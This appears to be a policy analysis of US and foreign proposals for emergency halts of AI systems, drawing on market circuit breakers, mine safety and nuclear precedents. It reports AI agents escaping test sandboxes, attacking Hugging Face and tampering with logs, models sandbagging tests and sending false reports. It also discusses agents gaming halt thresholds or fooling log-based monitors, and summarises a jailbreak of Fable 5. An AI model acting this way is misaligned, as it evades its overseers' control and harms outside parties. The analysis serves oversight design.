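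The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce act on an "imminent catastrophic risk" before anything had happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the threshold as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers would have to report much smaller events, including any loss of control, so the commentary concludes that the government would "see a lot" but could act only on large events.

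Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security act when a covered incident has occurred or is imminent. It should then set a minimum severity for concealment and loss of control, so that the Secretary cannot act early over minor chatbot misbehavior.

### Two readings of the July breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and H.R. 9917 excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing," so on a straightforward reading the attack was not a covered incident. Anadolu Agency took this view when the bill appeared, calling the breach a warning about what such systems could do and not necessarily an event that would have triggered the law.

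The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were outside OpenAI's control, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. On this reading, the agents left the test when they left their sandbox, so what they did afterwards counts. The log tampering could then qualify as concealment and the attack as a loss of control.

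This argument is weak because the bill does not define "other structured testing". It describes red-teaming as structured testing that meets several conditions, including a controlled environment. Other structured testing could therefore include tests outside a controlled environment, and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running when the agents reached Hugging Face. This broad reading fits the bill's wording slightly better, but a narrower one that excludes such tests fits its purpose. DHS would not want to have to choose between the two readings during an emergency.

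The requirement that a company offer its system to others may not exclude OpenAI's unreleased model from the bill either, because the definition of covered technology depends only on computing cost. DHS might argue that OpenAI is a covered entity because of the products it sells, and that an order can apply to any sufficiently expensive model it runs.

The testing exclusion would affect more than this breach. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes similar events at two other companies. Anthropic's models reached the internet from the test environments of outside contractors and broke into the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a test setup error gave it internet access. Under the first reading, the bill might not cover any of these events.

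CISA, which would enforce H.R. 9917, has asked companies to prepare for a kind of event that the bill may exclude. In October it joined NIST and the National Security Agency in publishing voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. Such actions count even if no one outside the company is harmed.

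The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since a company might avoid difficult tests if a bad result could bring a halt order. But a narrower exclusion would be enough. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), which Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June, exempts evasive behaviour only if a test designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in production. H.R. 9917 could instead exclude only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. This would protect ordinary red-teaming, and the bill would still clearly cover an attack on another company.

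### When stopping is worth the cost

The definition of a covered incident determines when the government may order a halt, but not whether it should. A simple decision rule is to stop when

p × H × s > C.

Here p is the probability of serious harm, H is the size of that harm, s is the share of it that a stop would avert, and C is the cost of stopping.

Suppose a model has probability p of causing $1 billion in harm. Shutting it down for a day would cost those affected a total of $50 million and avert 80 percent of the harm, so a shutdown is better than doing nothing if p is above 50 / (1,000 × 0.8), or 6.25 percent. Slowing the model would cost $2 million and avert 30 percent of the harm, so it is better than doing nothing if p is above 2 / (1,000 × 0.3), or about 0.7 percent.

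To choose between slowing and a shutdown, the Secretary would compare the extra cost of a shutdown with the extra harm it averts. A shutdown costs $48 million more than slowing and averts another 50 percent of the harm, or $500 million. It is therefore the better choice only if the probability of harm is above 48 / 500, or 9.6 percent. Slowing is best when the probability is between 0.7 and 9.6 percent.

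The share of harm that a halt averts depends on the kind of danger and usually falls with delay, as an agent starts more jobs on other companies' servers. The estimate of C also depends on who makes it. A developer has a reason to wait too long, because it loses revenue when it stops a model, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. An official may stop a model too readily, because the public would blame her for a disaster but probably not for customers' lost work.

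H.R. 9917 requires an order to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident but does not mention the downsides of stopping. DHS must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for individual orders. The FRONTIER Act does weigh benefits against risk in its standard for outside inspectors. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

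### Why most alarms would be false

People can easily overestimate the probability that an alarm signals a real emergency. Suppose an emergency occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95 percent of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, the monitor would detect 95 of 100 emergencies and give 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, would be real.

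Detecting more emergencies would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a monitor caught every emergency, only 9.1 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent of ordinary days instead would raise the share to 49 percent.

A second monitor can also help. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 percent of the days on which both sound an alarm will be real emergencies. The table applies the costs from the earlier example and shows the expected loss in each case, including the cost of the measure itself:

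| Evidence | Chance of an emergency | Keep running | Slow down | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reading | 0.1% | $1 million | $2.7 million | $50 million |
| One alarm | 8.7% | $87 million | $63 million | $67 million |
| Two independent alarms | 90% | $900 million | $632 million | $230 million |

If the developer could only run the model or shut it down, an alarm from one of the two monitors would justify a shutdown, even though more than nine in ten of these shutdowns would be unnecessary. A graduated response lets the developer slow the model after the first alarm and shut it down if the second monitor also raises one. Waiting for both alarms before acting would be worse, because in nearly 10 percent of emergencies at least one monitor would raise no alarm.

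A second monitor helps much less if it reads the same logs as the first, because an agent that altered those logs could deceive both.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often AI emergencies occur, which nobody knows. If they occurred on one day in 10,000, fewer than 1 percent of the first monitor's alarms would be real. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a switch could cause economic harm if "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". This is a good argument against a full shutdown on every alarm, but a weaker one against less disruptive measures such as slowing one account.

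### Automatic halts on stock markets

Stock exchanges have decades of experience with automatic halts, known as circuit breakers. American exchanges adopted them after October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 23 percent in a day. Under current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

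The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading as intended. That is plausible, but the group was judging its own industry's mechanism, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. The halts gave traders time to think, but traders still had reasons to sell, and on three of the four days the index finished below the level that had triggered the halt.

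Circuit breakers on individual shares have caused more trouble than market-wide ones. On August 24, 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, but not far enough for a market-wide halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold many shares. Traders could not value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading, so they withdrew, and the fund's price fell far below the value of its holdings, which set off more halts. Automatic stops on thousands of AI agents could interfere with one another in a similar way if the agents supply one another with data.

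In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Both halts took effect on January 4, the first trading day under the rule, and again on January 7, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that investors returning from the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

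Economists call this rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam predicted it in a 1994 theoretical paper, and in a later model by Hui Chen and colleagues, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), prices also become more volatile near the threshold. The evidence from real markets is mixed. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits found strong acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak acceleration towards the lower one, while a 2007 study of Spain found no magnet effect. The Chinese case fits the theory, but the market was already in a panic, so it is unclear how much of the selling the breaker caused.

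An AI agent that knew the threshold might rush to finish its task before a halt or stay just below the threshold. If the limit were 100 new computing jobs an hour, it could start 99. Developers can make this harder by also limiting the total over a longer period and by keeping some thresholds secret.

### Knight Capital and limits on a firm's own orders

Market-wide circuit breakers respond to falling prices, whatever the cause. Brokers also need controls on their own computers, as Knight Capital's failure on August 1, 2012 showed. Knight, a large American trading firm, had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new instructions accidentally activated. The function did not register when orders had been filled, so it kept sending them.

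In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

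A federal rule already covered such controls. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automated checks that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and reject apparently erroneous ones. Brokers must control these checks themselves, review them regularly and have their chief executives certify them every year. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop new orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013.

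An automatic limit of this kind only has to count orders or money and be able to stop them, so nobody needs to understand why a computer is misbehaving. The 97 emails could not stop orders, and the staff who received them did not recognise the danger in time.

### Which AI measurements could work like a price

A share price works well as an automatic trigger because it is public, constantly updated and undisputed. The closest equivalents in AI are counts of an agent's actions, recorded by equipment the agent cannot access.

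Some of these counts should be zero. The agents in OpenAI's July test were not supposed to communicate, so a single message between them would have shown a fault. A connection from a sealed test environment to the open internet is an equally clear sign. Even if a configuration mistake caused it, the isolation has failed and the test should stop. Stopping also causes little disruption, because no customers depend on the test. A federal rule could therefore require an automatic stop for any test of dangerous capabilities that is meant to run in isolation.

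Counting connections would not catch every incident. Hoefer recounts that between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website. If the test allowed web browsing, a count of connections would probably not have distinguished the real form from the practice one.

Agents in commercial use need to spend money and start jobs, so their limits cannot be zero. A developer or customer could still cap an agent's spending or its actions per minute, much as Knight should have capped its orders. The right cap would vary widely between customers, so exceeding it should pause that agent for review and leave the model running for everyone else.

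Classifiers continuously produce a score that estimates danger, but the developer can change what the score means by retraining the classifier. The score is therefore better suited to triggering a mild response, such as diverting a request to a weaker model, than a complete halt.

Capability test results would be much worse as automatic triggers. Developers run these tests only occasionally, and research that Perez cites has found that models can deliberately underperform on them. Hidden intentions and unintended goals are even harder to measure, and reliable damage estimates are available only after the event. DHS would need human judgement for most of what H.R. 9917 counts as a covered incident.

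Interference with a shutdown could trigger an automatic halt. If a model's processes are still running a minute after a stop command, a separate device could revoke its credentials or cut off its chips before anyone determines why the command failed.

### How quickly the evidence arrives

Officials will depend on developers for most of their evidence. H.R. 9917 would give a company 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it. H.R. 9477 would allow seven days from when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity has occurred. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

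None of these deadlines would have required a report while the July attack was under way. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the breach on July 21. If the clock had started that day, reports would have been due on July 24 under the FRONTIER Act, July 28 under H.R. 9477 and August 5 under H.R. 9917.

A short reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time before a company notices the problem. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company did not detect it until late September, and told the police in early October. Even a duty to report immediately would have removed only the delay between detecting the tip and telling the police. CISA could also require developers to review the records of tests with internet access within, say, 24 hours. The October guidance calls for logs that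 resist tampering, which would make those reviews more reliable.

The victim of an attack may be the first to notice it, as Hugging Face was, but not know whose agents are responsible. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The victim could use an identifier attached to an agent's requests to find out whom to call. An agent might remove its identifier to avoid detection, so a service could refuse requests without one.

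Reports of near misses would help officials estimate how often emergencies arise. H.R. 9477 requires developers to report some near misses, including cases in which serious harm was likely and only luck or somebody else's action prevented it. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement. The October guidance creates voluntary channels for companies to report near misses to federal agencies.

Hoefer notes that a company's candid account of what failed and what its engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. H.R. 9477 generally bars the use of a report in lawsuits or enforcement against the developer that submitted it, but lets agencies use it to prevent a risk to public safety. A report could therefore support an emergency halt without becoming evidence for a fine over the incident itself. H.R. 9917 has no comparable limit and would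 send the report to the department that can both order a halt and impose fines.

Officials who receive an incident report may not act on it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act does not require officials to pass a developer's incident report to the Secretary, and gives them no power to demand further documents. H.R. 9917 does give DHS subpoena power, so the department could investigate an incomplete report.

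The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the disclosure process. H.R. 9477 is more practical. It requires faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and lets developers report before all the facts are known and add details later. H.R. 9917 could do the same by requiring an alert within an hour of discovering an ongoing incident and keeping its 15-day deadline for the full report.

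## Who may order a halt

No American law gives an agency a general power to halt AI systems. When the Commerce Department forced two AI models offline in June 2026, days after their release, it relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control what companies send abroad.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

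*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter formally required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans, but it could not sort its users by nationality in time. Within hours it switched off both models for everybody and left its other models running.

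Commerce could have learned that a ban on foreigners would also cut off every American customer if it had first asked Anthropic how the company would comply. H.R. 9917 would not prevent a repeat, because it does not require the Secretary of Homeland Security to ask a company what it can carry out before giving it an order.

### Export control as a halting power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Commerce had never used one to bar all foreigners everywhere from a product.

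The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws. But it knows of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign person regardless of country, as the letter did.

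It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau treated remote use of software as outside its control. In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

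Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this because the regulations on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude machine-readable software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a stronger argument, that some of the model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. His theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

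An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

Even if a court upheld the order, export law would be a poor general emergency power. It controls who receives a technology and has little to do with how a system behaves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they were running on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so Commerce would have struggled to describe the danger as an export.

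### The disputed evidence

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary, a trusted partner showed officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

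Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the company also claims that it received a 90-minute ultimatum and that nobody had genuinely asked it to cooperate. Anthropic and the government give conflicting accounts of whether the company first got a chance to fix the problem. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, observes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that nothing public shows which account is true.

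Anthropic gave the research paper on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, and CEPA describes what was in it. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, planted some more, and asked the models to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", an ordinary request from a programmer. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders use models to find and repair flaws every day.

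Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company tried to reproduce the results with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and it had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer. But anyone who has the paper, as Amazon and the government do, can easily check the claim.

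How much this evidence matters depends on the standard a regulator applies. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. Under an incremental-risk standard, the government acts only if a model lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. Under a capability-based standard, the government can act on a sensitive capability even if other models have it too. Anthropic's tests are a defence only under the incremental-risk standard, where they are a strong one.

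Hoefer thinks the capability-based standard is better than its critics admit, because a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread. The standard is also easier to apply, since officials do not have to know what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive, so the standard would allow a halt to almost any of them.

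Incremental risk is the better test for an emergency halt of a model already in use. If attackers can get the same help from another model that stays online, a halt prevents almost none of the harm but is just as disruptive as if no other model posed the same danger. A capability-based standard makes more sense before release, when waiting is less disruptive.

The government may have had better evidence than it disclosed. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, the government had a stronger case for restricting Mythos than the jailbreak alone provided, although this concern would not explain a ban on allied governments.

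Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How access came back

Restrictions ended in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, although the government knew exactly who would be using it.

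Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the department's own experts did not share the alarm behind the order.

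Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. To get the controls lifted, the company had promised to look harder for security risks, tell the government about malicious use of its models, and work with it on protocols for future releases. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

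President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up only a voluntary review of new models. Four weeks later, Secretary Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A developer may reasonably conclude that the review is no longer optional.

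### A power without a procedure

Before Commerce grants an ordinary export licence, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. Kessler said no such review took place before the June letter and that the law did not require one. A single department could therefore withdraw a product from users worldwide with fewer checks than it would apply to an ordinary export licence.

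On June 18, four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical tests supported the order, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to respond. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, and who in the administration would decide. Lieu and Obernolte both signed the letter, and introduced rival bills the following month. A law authorizing halts ought to settle these questions before an emergency.

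Without a set procedure, no one could rule out a political motive either. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. These facts don't prove retaliation, and Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act. But a published standard would have let Commerce show that it was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

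The order also harmed people outside the dispute. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". If a halt order can reach foreign users, the procedure should allow exemptions for those whose loss of access would create a greater danger than their continued access.

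Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should hold this power and what limits to place on it.

### Five places to put the power

Congress could leave the decision to the company or give it to one of several federal bodies. The main differences are these:

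| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone (AI Emergency Button Act) | Minutes, once staff see the danger | Best knowledge of its own system | Mainly to owners and customers | Officials can press it informally |
| Homeland Security, through CISA (H.R. 9917) | Hours or days, after consulting two other officials | Strong on cyberattacks, less on AI models | Report to Congress and court review | High |
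| Commerce, under export control | Same day, by private letter | CAISI tests models | No public reasons required | High |
| A specialised agency | Fast if the law allows emergency orders | Potentially the best in government | Depends on its statute | Lower if a commission runs it |
| Several authorities jointly | Slowest | Combined | Shared, so blame is harder to assign | Lower if the members are independent |

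Senator Kennedy's bill leaves the decision with the company. This suits dangers that the company can see and wants to stop, but it fails if the company does not recognise the danger or disagrees with the government about it. Under the bill, Anthropic's judgement would have prevailed in June. On the public evidence, that might have been the right result, but another developer could be just as confident and wrong.

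Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through CISA's director and would need the advice, but not the agreement, of the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Their advice matters because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and intelligence agencies may know who is attacking a model. CISA has experience responding to cyberattacks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. The President can also dismiss CISA's director, as President Trump did in November 2020 after Christopher Krebs, the agency's first director, contradicted his claims of election fraud.

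After an order, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the decision. The House text sets no deadline for the report, so it could arrive long after the halt had ended. The text also does not limit the Commerce Department's export powers. If the bill passed, a future Commerce Secretary could avoid its conditions by sending another private letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new law the only basis for halting a model already in use.

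The FRONTIER Act would keep the power in the Commerce Department but give it a firmer legal basis, because the Secretary could suspend a model without treating anything as an export. WLRN reports that the bill would also create an under secretary for AI security, who would license the outside inspectors. This would put the testers and the decision-maker in one department. But the department also promotes American business, and an official with both jobs may hesitate to shut down a leading exporter. For a similar reason, the Interior Department separated safety enforcement from the leasing of drilling rights after the Macondo disaster.

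A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would write safety rules and review models. The bill's sponsors also want to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the review process was running (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). This limit is a tenth of California's threshold, so the pause would affect many more models than H.R. 9917 is likely to cover.

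A new department could recruit people who understand frontier models, but it would take time to build and have to compete with AI companies' salaries. It would not be independent of the President, who can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more protection because its five commissioners serve staggered terms and no more than three can belong to one party. But President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause, so even a commission offers limited protection.

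### What joint approval gains and loses

Requiring several authorities to agree makes an abusive or mistaken halt less likely, but it also makes a necessary one less likely. Suppose each of three officials would approve a justified halt 90 percent of the time and an unjustified one 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Approval needed | Justified halts that go ahead | Unjustified halts that go ahead |
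|---|---|---|
| One named official | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 49% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

With these invented figures, a two-of-three rule is better than a single official on both counts. Unanimity would block more than a quarter of the halts that should happen. H.R. 9917 is closest to the first row because the other two officials only give advice.

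The improvement from a two-of-three rule depends on the officials' independence. The three named in H.R. 9917 all serve the same President, so they may all vote as he wants, whether to order a halt or to prevent one. They may also rely on the same briefing from the developer. The rule would work better if at least one member had a fixed term and their own technical staff.

Joint approval also takes time. To avoid delaying urgent halts, Congress could let one official order a halt for up to, say, 72 hours and require a second official to approve anything longer. Under that rule, a withdrawal like the one in June, which lasted more than two weeks on one department's authority, would have needed a second approval to continue past 72 hours.

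### Mine inspectors and imminent danger

Federal law already lets some junior officials stop work. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area. The inspector does not need permission from a court or a superior, or proof that the company broke a rule. The act defines imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can remove it.

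For example, a mine inspector who finds explosive gas in one tunnel decides how far the danger extends and orders that part of the mine closed. Work can continue in the rest of the mine. People needed to remove the danger may stay or go back in, and the order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone.

The June directive lacked all these limits. It had no stated end and, in practice, covered everyone. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An AI halting law could borrow from the mine act by requiring the official to name the dangerous account, capability or model, and by exempting the people repairing it.

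The mine act also allows preventive action, so an inspector may evacuate a tunnel before an explosion. The FRONTIER Act does the same, but only a Cabinet secretary may make the decision, and the danger must be much larger.

Giving this power to an AI inspector would be harder. A mine inspector can measure gas with a handheld instrument and usually has years of experience in mining. The law also requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, so inspectors know the sites. No federal inspector regularly visits AI laboratories, and the evidence of danger may be scattered through millions of lines of logs. A wrongful order would also do more harm, because stopping a widely used model affects its customers everywhere, while closing one tunnel affects one company. On-the-spot orders would therefore best suit narrow measures, such as ending a dangerous test or suspending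 one agent's internet access. Higher officials would decide on a complete shutdown.

Local halts also have limited effect on a company that keeps creating dangers. Inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders of various kinds at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2009. Each time, the company could correct the problem and resume work. In April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners. A regulator that repeatedly stops the same developer's agents would need a further power to act against the developer itself.

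### The order that was never issued at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately when public health or safety requires it. In March 1979 it shut down five reactors after finding an error in a method used to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. In 2001 it prepared a shutdown order for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but did not issue it.

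Early that year, inspectors at another plant had found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would escape from the reactor. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have this problem to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, at the end of March 2002.

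NRC staff doubted that this was safe and drafted an order requiring a shutdown by the December deadline. After negotiating with the company, the agency agreed to let Davis-Besse run until February 16, about seven weeks past the date in the draft order, if it took extra precautions.

In early March, workers repairing the cracked tubes found a hole in the lid roughly the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure there, and it was not designed to do so.

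The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency had informally set itself an unreasonably high burden of proof. Its rules let it act when it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, but in practice it seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing one.

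Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, defended the staff's judgement against these criticisms. He had a point, since the staff had been worried about cracks and did not know about the hole. But they knew that FirstEnergy had not inspected the tubes thoroughly enough to rule out serious cracking, which was a reason to shut the reactor down and inspect them. In 2004 Congress's audit office found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down.

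The NRC had engineers, inspectors at the plant, commissioners with fixed terms and a clear legal power to order a shutdown. No body proposed in the current AI bills would start with as much of what a halting authority needs. The NRC's decision still went wrong because the cost of a shutdown was certain and immediate, while the danger was uncertain. A new AI regulator would face the same pressure from a developer whose customers depend on its model.

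H.R. 9917 could make that hesitation worse, because the Secretary has to determine that an incident "has occurred" before acting. A better standard would allow a short halt when there is credible evidence of serious danger and the developer cannot provide reasonable assurance that continued operation is safe. This would put the burden on the developer, which holds the logs. To prevent a repeat of June, the agency should have to give the developer its evidence in writing within a day or two of the order.

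### Halting powers abroad

The European Union's AI Act divides the power to halt AI between users and regulators. It will require high-risk systems to have a stop button for the person overseeing them. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can order a provider to limit a model's availability, take it off the market or recall it. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

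This process gives the provider a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, which Anthropic says it did not get in June. But it is closer to a product recall than to an emergency stop, and could be too slow for an agent already attacking other systems.

In South Korea, any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown, which lets each agency apply its own expertise. The health ministry could act on a medical system and the transport ministry on a vehicle. But several agencies might make conflicting demands about a general-purpose model used in all their industries. The company can decline for good cause, which protects it from a mistaken demand but could delay a shutdown in a real emergency.

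Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister give regulated operators binding directions when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A minister who can direct a data centre may not need the AI developer's cooperation to halt a system, though the bill is not a dedicated AI halting law.

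Most American bills do not provide for halt orders to infrastructure providers such as cloud companies. An order under H.R. 9917 can go only to a covered entity, so the Secretary could not tell a separate cloud company to withhold its chips from a developer that had lost control of its own systems. Perez proposes an emergency power to order halts at the infrastructure level. Because such a halt can also cut off unrelated customers, Congress could reserve it for cases where the developer refuses or cannot carry out a halt order.

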